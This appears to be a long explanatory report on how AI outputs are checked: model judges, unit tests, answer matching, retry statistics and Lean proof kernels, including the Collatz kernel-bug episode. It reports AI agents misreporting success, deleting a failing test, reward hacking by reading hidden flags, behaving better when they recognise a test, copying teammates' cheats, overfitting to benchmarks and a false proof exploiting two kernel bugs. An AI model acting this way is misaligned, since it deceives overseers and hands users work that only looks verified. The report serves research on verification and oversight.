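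The extra leniency might come from a general preference for a model's own answers, right or wrong, rather than from shared blind spots. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further answers, half of them correct. The models also favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This difference varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma-4 but close to zero for MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio. A general preference therefore explains part of the effect, and may explain most of it for some models.

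Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help. In 79% of cases, the model repeated its original error or gave an answer compatible with it. When Jin and colleagues used this method as a check, accepting any answer that matched the new solution, they accepted about 90% of wrong answers on average. The model read the image the same way both times, even though it had no access to its first attempt.

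These errors can persist when a system uses the verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which each model revised its answer after seeing its own verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted.

The 71% figure probably doesn't apply to larger models or other subjects. In a side comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The odds ratios are better evidence about independence because they compare how different judges treated the same wrong answers.

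### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A judge's false-accept rate also depends on how capable the generator is. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters check one another's answers to 4,444 problems. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge, and reasoning in ordinary language.

In all three domains, most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest generators. But checkers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as generators got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The knowledge and reasoning problems showed the same trend. On the reasoning problems, both GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B rejected fewer than half of the strongest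 generator's wrong answers.

Harder questions can't explain this trend, because Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Weak and strong generators made different kinds of errors. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or never reached a final answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly noted that adding 2 to an odd prime gives an odd number, then counted that case as even a few lines later. Strong generators more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reasoned consistently from there.

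Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one. The stronger generator's accepted answers may still be more reliable because more of its answers were correct before checking, but checking narrows the gap. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

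The models in this study are all well behind today's best. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend with a 235-billion-parameter checker and with two checkers that reason at length before giving a verdict, but it may not be as strong in current models. The recent code reviewers accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs, which doesn't necessarily contradict the trend, because those programs contained planted faults rather than a strong generator's own errors.

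### Does a checker from another family help?

A model family is a set of related models from one developer, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. They measured the benefit as

gain = r − p

where, as before, p is the share of the generator's answers that are correct and r is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If 80% of answers are correct before checking and 93% of the accepted ones are correct, the gain is 13 points.

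Among the newer reasoning models, gains from checking were largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. More accurate models accepted more of their own errors and of those made by other models in their family, but slightly fewer of the errors made by models from other families.

Cross-family checking may have an advantage partly because the checker's task is easier. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker generators, which make more errors. Zhou and colleagues found that these generators' errors are also easier to detect. Lu and colleagues' averages don't separate this effect from independence, whereas Jin and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for the generator.

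Self-checking may also add little because some models already check their work while answering, so another check by the same model mostly repeats it. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence that similarity matters by measuring how closely two models' solutions resembled each other in wording and content. The more similar the solutions, the more of the generator's wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the models came from different families. But two strong models may write similar solutions because both are strong, so this correlation doesn't isolate the cause either.

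Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accepted the same false claims about as often as two from the same family. The models judged a fixed set of claims instead of each other's answers, and the researchers read each model's verdict with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models belong to the same family is a poor guide to how that pair will perform.

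Gorbett and colleagues did not have models judge one another's work, where errors may be more closely correlated. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that models are more lenient when judging themselves. It suggests that choosing a checker from another developer is a weak substitute for measuring the errors the two models share.

### When accuracy matters more than independence

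A more accurate judge can catch more errors than a more independent one. Gorbett and colleagues show why with a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share both would accept if their errors were unrelated. The second is the covariance, which was the gap between 9% and 13% in the earlier example with easy and hard questions.

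Suppose a generator accepts 20% of false claims, and a user can choose between two checkers. The first accepts 10% of false claims, and its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the generator's. The second accepts 20%, with a correlation of 0.2. With the first checker, 2% + 4.8% = 6.8% of false claims get past both the generator and the checker. With the second, 4% + 3.2% = 7.2% do. The more accurate checker is slightly better even though its errors are twice as correlated with the generator's. If the second checker's correlation fell below about 0.175, it would become the better choice.

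The share of false claims that both models accept can't exceed the share accepted by the more accurate model. If the generator accepts 20% of false claims and the checker accepts 1%, then at most 1% get past both, or one in 20 of the generator's errors, however closely the two models' errors are correlated. Accuracy therefore matters most when the checker is much better than the generator at the task. If both accept 20%, the checker could miss all of the generator's errors, and how many it misses depends entirely on the correlation.

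When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' ordinary yes-or-no outputs with linear probes, greater accuracy reduced the number of shared errors. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the correlation between their errors rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28. The comparison favours the probes because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not, but it shows that two models can share fewer errors without their errors becoming less correlated.

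A stronger judge is not always more accurate on the cases that need checking. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a judge shrank on easy problems, where both recognised correct answers, and on the hardest ones, where neither was reliable. It also shrank when the generator was strong. In all these cases, checking improved the results by at most about ten points, so using the stronger judge added little.

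Independence doesn't help a user much if a weaker judge rejects the generator's correct answers. Kim and colleagues graded models by whether their answers matched those of a judge model. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they counted shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had answered incorrectly themselves.

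Choosing between accuracy and independence requires estimating both, which normally means labelling answers from the task. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no labels. They show two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed 30 to 78% of the errors shared by their ordinary outputs. It cannot detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels these look the same as correct verdicts.

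Better evidence can make a judge both more accurate and more independent. Jin and colleagues had a model identify the visual detail that separated the proposed answer from a rival one, look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and then decide which answer the detail supported. On average, the model accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with about 73% when given a plain request. But it also rejected many more correct answers, and its acceptance of an answer multiplied the odds that the answer was correct by only about 1.6.

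In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models to check statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models gave a correct verdict 48% of the time without help and 57% of the time when the prompt included the coordinate needed to decide. A true but irrelevant coordinate brought no improvement. Given the relevant coordinate, one line of ordinary code could have made the comparison without error.

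## What does passing a test show?

That line of code would be a test. A test runs an AI's output, or compares it with something a person stored in advance, and reports whether the result is as expected. For programs, developers mostly use unit tests, each of which calls one piece of code with a chosen input and checks the result. Answer matching compares a final answer, such as the number at the end of a mathematics problem, with a stored key. A simulator runs the output in an artificial environment and records what happens, as when engineers try a route planner in a virtual city. Looking up a citation in a catalogue is also a test.

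### Verdicts that ignore the generator's explanation

Epoch AI, a research group, describes how unit tests work in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, then writes a patch. Software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and should now pass. The second set passed both before and after that fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else.

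Models often add a summary explaining why their patch is right. The summary can be false and may mislead a model judge or a hurried reviewer, but it has no effect on a test's result. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

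The protection disappears if the generator can change the tests. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent updating a project's tests deleted one that it had failed to convert and reported the job as complete. Running the remaining tests would not have revealed the deletion. A test also won't catch a misreading of the task that the test's author shares with the AI.

Tests can reject correct work too. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their tests from the pull requests that made the original repairs. OpenAI points out that these tests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. For example, a patch that reports an error correctly but in different words might fail. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

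### Matching answers to a key

Even comparing an answer with a key takes some judgement, since 1/2, 0.5 and 50% can all be the same answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) compared four matching rules with human verdicts on 5,556 answers to mathematics problems.

| Rule | What counts as a match | Coverage | Accuracy where it gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Exactly the same characters | 100% | 75.9% |
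| Loose | The same characters, ignoring spacing and some typesetting commands | 100% | 89.5% |
| Numeric | Numbers that are equal to within one part in 10,000 | 30.9% | 98.2% |
| Flexible | As numeric, but also handles fractions, percentages and lists in any order | 36.4% | 97.4% |

The rules that interpret numbers are more accurate but can't read most of the answers. Part of their advantage may come from being tested on easier answers, since nobody scored the strict and loose rules on the same subset. Xin also chose the sample partly by whether the rules agreed, so the percentages don't apply to everyday answers. The strict rule did worst on answers with units, where it was right only 60% of the time.

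These errors matter most when developers use answer matching to train a model. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same question, a checker marks each one, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Averaging over a group should reduce the effect of the checker's mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Xin tested this with 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and found that the checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53.

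Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such a group carries:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of answers, ρ is the correlation between the checker's errors on them, and n is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With k = 8 and ρ = 0.53, n is 8 / 4.71, or about 1.7. Adding more answers hardly helps, because n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.9. Someone who estimated a checker's error rate from eight answers to each of 1,000 questions would therefore have the equivalent of about 1,700 independent answers instead of 8,000.

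One likely cause is that answers to the same question tend to take the same form. If a rule misreads one square root, it will probably misread the other seven. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. But differences in difficulty between questions can produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example with easy and hard questions, and Xin did not separate the two causes. Xin also computed the correlation from the rules' verdicts without using the human labels. The figure of 1.7 is best taken as a sign that errors cluster heavily in this model's answers, and other models and checkers may give a different number.

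### The properties that nobody wrote down

Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog had a coding agent write a server compatible with Redis, a widely used data store. Within a few hours they had one that compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. For instance, its error messages differed from Redis's in ways that looked reasonable.

The engineers then added checks in layers, each new one in response to something the previous layer had missed. The first was a very simple reference model that ran alongside the server and compared responses after every operation. It caught basic errors in what the server returned, but it couldn't trigger faults that depend on the timing of events, so the engineers built a simulator that controls the order of events and injects failures. A simulator extends coverage to such faults, but its author still has to think of the kinds of failure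 to simulate.

An output can pass its tests and still be useless if the tests leave out a requirement. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The useless database passed its tests. A test that restarted the database and tried to read the data back would presumably have failed, but somebody has to think of writing such a test. People take it for granted that a database keeps data, which may be why this kind of requirement is easy to leave out.

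### What maintainers think of patches that pass

One study directly compared test results with expert judgement of AI-written patches. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, reviewed patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. After an adjustment for their own inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

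The adjustment is based on human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers reviewed 47 of these without being told which they were, and accepted only 68%. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This treats 68% as the maintainers' true-accept rate, and assumes that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they do accept some bad patches, the share of passing patches that deserve merging is lower than the adjusted figure. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the patches that passed the tests.

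Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that passes without solving the problem is a false acceptance on the property the tests were meant to check. Poor style is a gap in coverage, because tests of a program's behaviour don't measure how readable its code is.

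The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality.

Maintainers also reviewed a small, non-random sample of patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 problems.

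The comparison probably overstates the problem for current systems. All five models are well behind today's, and none could revise its patch after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. One round of comments might have resolved many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. Still, the tests in SWE-bench Verified are better than most, since people had screened them for fairness, and the study covers real projects with real maintainers. A pass rate on tests like these is closer to an upper limit on the share of useful patches than to an estimate of it.

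### Retrying until a check passes

Tests take few resources to run, so an obvious way to use one is to have the AI keep trying until its answer passes. How much we can trust that answer depends heavily on how hard the task is for the AI.

Suppose the test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and that each try is independent of the others. The probability that the first passing answer is wrong is

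(1 − p)α / (p + (1 − p)α)

where p is the chance that a single try is correct and α is the false-accept rate. If the AI is right on half its tries, this is 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%. If it is right on only 2% of them, it is 0.049 / 0.069, or about 71%. The test is the same in both cases. On the hard task, though, the AI produces 49 wrong answers for every correct one, and about two and a half of those 49 pass.

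The formula is Bayes' rule for a single check and doesn't depend on the number of tries. A passing answer to a given task is equally trustworthy whether it took one attempt or fifty, but retrying makes a hard task more likely to end in a pass. If the AI gets one try at each of 1,000 tasks, with a 2% chance of answering each correctly, on average 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones will pass. The other 931 tasks end in a visible failure. If the AI instead retries until every task passes, the user gets about 290 correct answers and 710 wrong ones. Retrying has replaced the 931 visible failures with 270 more correct answers and 661 errors that look like successes.

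The effect is easy to miss in a mixture of tasks. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of answering correctly on half the tasks and a 2% chance on the other half. With a single try each, about 12% of passing answers are wrong, because most answers to the hard tasks fail the test and drop out. With unlimited retries, every task ends in a pass, and the share of passing answers that are wrong rises to 38%. A user who had measured the 12% and then switched on retries would not see this increase in the test results.

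Lowering the false-accept rate helps, but to bring the share of wrong answers on the hard tasks down to 5%, the test could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,000. Limiting the number of tries is easier. It leaves more tasks unsolved, but these are mainly the tasks on which a pass would have been the weakest evidence of a correct answer.

The arithmetic also applies to tests that aren't random. An ordinary unit test gives the same result on the same program every time, and a 5% false-accept rate may mean that the test accepts one in 20 of the wrong programs the AI tends to write. The AI then retries until it writes either a correct program or a wrong one that the test accepts. A real agent also reads the error messages between tries, which helps it find real fixes but can also lead it to a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

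### How often agents cheat

Some agents look for such shortcuts deliberately, or at least do things that would count as cheating if a person did them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. In such tasks, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by submitting a hidden string called a flag, which software compares with the stored one. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, which left an honest success rate of 26.1%. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test environment's files. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for passes that rely on information an agent was not supposed to have.

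In these tasks, the agents submitted the right flag, and the answer-matching software correctly accepted it. But the evaluators wanted to know whether the agents could break into the system, and a matching flag is evidence of that only if the agents had no easier way to get it.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not end it. Under the strictest of the three prompts, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it.

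More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
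|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a test. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

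Even a low rate of cheating can matter to someone who relies on a test. With the test that has a 5% false-accept rate and an AI that is right half the time, about 5% of passing answers are wrong. If the AI also cheats and passes in 4% of runs, then out of 1,000 runs, 40 pass by cheating, 480 pass honestly with a correct answer and 24 pass with an honest mistake. About 12% of passing answers are then mistakes or cheats, more than twice the earlier share.

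Tests may also understate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

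### Why a test's accuracy may not last

When a developer rewards an AI for passing a test, the AI's wrong outputs change, and so does the test's false-accept rate. Suppose a test accepts 5% of an AI's wrong programs and rejects the rest. Training on the test's verdicts makes the kinds of wrong program it accepts more common, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. If each round of training doubles their odds relative to other wrong programs, the false-accept rate rises from 5% to 63% after five rounds, even though the test is unchanged. The AI may also be producing more correct programs by then, so its overall pass rate can look excellent.

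Something similar can happen without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with agents that shared a record of their work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. That fell to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An error rate measured on agents working alone would therefore far understate the error rate of a team in which one cheat had already been accepted.

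Agents can also tailor a program so closely to a benchmark that its score no longer predicts its performance on other work. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine built by AI agents that reportedly runs a standard benchmark 22 to 61 times faster than two conventional engines. One of those engines, Umbra, needs about 540 milliseconds for the benchmark's queries on one machine. Reading the necessary data from memory takes about 280 of those, so an engine that processed the queries in the usual way could be at most about twice as fast as Umbra. The agents got their largest gains by preparing data structures for each query in advance. In a mode without those structures, they wrote the numbering scheme of the benchmark's artificial customers and orders into the code, so the engine could calculate where a record was instead of searching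 for it. A company with other queries and real customers could not expect the same speeds. The benchmark has rules meant to prevent such tailoring, but most people who publish unofficial results ignore them.

The usual defence is to keep some tests hidden from the generator. *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (danluu) describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine with access to a public benchmark, and tailored the engine heavily to it. After the developers warned the agent that they had a second, hidden benchmark, it made its optimisations more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark became acceptable. Hidden tests remain useful only while the generator learns nothing from their results. If developers repeatedly select the version that does best on the hidden tests, they are optimising for those tests too.

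Hidden tests also cover only a sample of possible inputs, so an output can pass all of them and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried. As Lorica notes, a formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, which removes this gap for any property that someone has stated precisely.

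## How far can a proof checker be trusted?

A formal proof covers even the inputs that nobody tested, but only if the software that checked it was right to accept it. Designers of proof assistants therefore try to keep the software that has to be right very small. The large program that helps people and AI systems write proofs may contain many bugs, but only the small kernel decides whether a finished proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that a reader can therefore ignore any bugs in the search for the proof and rely on the kernel alone, a benefit known as the de Bruijn criterion.

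### How a kernel checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" also holds. The part after `:=` is the proof. Its first item, h.2, is the second half of h and proves q. Its second item, h.1, proves p. The kernel works out what each item proves and compares the result with the statement. A proof of "q and p" must contain a proof of q followed by a proof of p, so the kernel accepts this one. It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, because the first item there proves p instead of q.

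Other steps are calculations. If S(n) is the number after n, then 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules, a + 0 = a and a + S(n) = S(a + n). To check that 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel can apply the second rule to get S(1 + 0) and the first to get S(1), which is 2. A supposed proof that 1 + 1 = 3 fails because the two sides evaluate to different numbers.

Long proofs combine many steps like these, and people seldom write them all out. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble it, or they have an AI write everything. If a buggy tactic or an AI produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. Neither comments in the code nor the author's reputation affects whether the kernel accepts a proof.

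AI has made this kind of checking much more widely usable. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. This year Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Checks around the kernel

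When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the files the kernel received. An AI-written project could still mislead its user by including an axiom that assumes the conclusion, changing a definition that the statement depends on, or running code that tampers with Lean during compilation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and recommends the strictest of four levels of checking for them, each adding to the protection of the previous ones.

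| Level of checking | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file and shows check marks | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, given the theorems it uses |
| List the axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra assumptions anywhere in the chain of theorems |
| Run the compiled files through the kernel again | Catches theorems that code added without sending them to the kernel |
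| Use the comparator tool with several kernels | Guards against hostile code, an altered statement, and bugs in some but not all of the kernels |

Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns constructions that treat related objects as the same. If a proof uses any other axiom, the theorem depends on a further assumption.

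Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows how a user who doesn't check the axiom list can be misled. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code instead of having the kernel do it step by step. Ilunga, of the security company Trail of Bits, found a text-cutting function for which the two methods gave different results. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Ilunga could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed its check marks. The kernel had no bug, and the axiom list showed a fourth entry recording that the proof relied on compiled code.

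### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition of it. In ordinary notation, for every complex number s,

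if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

No referee could have checked Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the usual way. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge published only Lean code and a four-page note, because a prose version had run past 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. Reading the 17 million lines of code at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

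Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used the coding agent Claude Code to run most of the levels of checking within hours. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the definitions that the theorem's statement relies on.

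Volunteers also checked that the library proved the right theorem and not another one under the same name. They wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann Hypothesis with its proof left blank. Two separate tools then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and they matched, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

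Some of the kernels then checked the compiled files one at a time, while others read an export, a single file that contains the complete proof as plain data. An export can't run any code, so malicious instructions in the original project can't interfere with the check.

| Kernel | Programming language | What it accepted | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Every compiled file | Not given |
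| lean4lean | Lean | Every compiled file | Not given |
| nanoda | Rust | The full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | The full export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |

Multiplying the running times by the number of threads gives at most 37 hours of processor time for nanoda and 3.5 hours for con-leche. The export is 61.6 gigabytes. Checking it takes about 50 gigabytes of memory with con-leche and about 100 with the comparator tool. Most laptops have far less memory than that, but a rented server can have enough.

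Compiling a huge project from its source can be harder. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. A checker who depends on the developer's hardware is less independent of the developer than one would like. An export reduces this problem, because anyone with enough memory can check it without compiling the project. It doesn't matter who made the export, since the file contains both the statement and the proof.

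The versions of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, that came with Lean at the time stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer con-leche handled the definition, and Maier reports that con-ron later accepted the proof too. The official kernel can use only one thread, and Maier found that its run over the full export was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, although the Lean and Mathlib communities had listed it the day before among the checkers that had accepted the export. The discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had accepted every compiled file separately.

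By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, and no kernel had rejected it. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Four months earlier, two kernels had accepted an incorrect proof. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

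On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean that had no unfinished steps. It passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and leads its development, traces this to two unrelated bugs.

The official kernel's bug concerned nested definitions. A programmer might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, which uses "tree" inside another type, "list". The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the translation dropped that parameter and the kernel never checked it. A proof could therefore put an expression there that broke the rules of the logic, and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, but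 the code sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had a bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that extract one component from a larger object. It didn't verify that a projection named the right type of object. This faulty check accepted the bad expression in Kumar's proof, so the proof got past both kernels.

Two kernels with unrelated bugs can still accept the same false proof if someone designs it to exploit both. If each kernel wrongly accepts one in a million proofs that contain an accidental mistake, and these errors are independent, only one such proof in a trillion would pass both. But a person or AI that knows of a suitable bug in each kernel can write a false proof that passes both every time.

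It is unclear how the AI arrived at this combination. Nanoda's developers learned of their bug and fixed it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs. He adds in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

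Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel. Mario Carneiro wrote it in a different programming language but ported the handling of these definitions from the official kernel, so it lacked the same check. Counting kernels, or the languages they use, can therefore overstate how many independent checks a proof has passed.

Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

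### Do separate kernels catch each other's errors?

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed the episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compares storing complete proofs for a second checker, which takes a great deal of memory, to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down.

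De Moura reported contrary evidence two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs. It found several, for which de Moura lists six fixes. The second kernel, nanoda, caught every bug, so it would have stopped proofs that exploited any of them.

This answers much of Paulson's objection, but the test favoured nanoda. Selsam was looking for bugs in Lean's kernel, and nothing in de Moura's account suggests that Selsam was also trying to get past nanoda. An attacker who needed both kernels to accept a proof would discard every bug that nanoda caught and keep looking. The Collatz proof is the only known case here that got past both, and the version of nanoda it got past was outdated. On this evidence, a separate kernel protects well against bugs that someone exploits without planning for the second kernel, and less well against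 a determined attacker. Neither case yields a meaningful false-accept rate, because the known failures come from deliberate searches and not from a sample of ordinary proofs.

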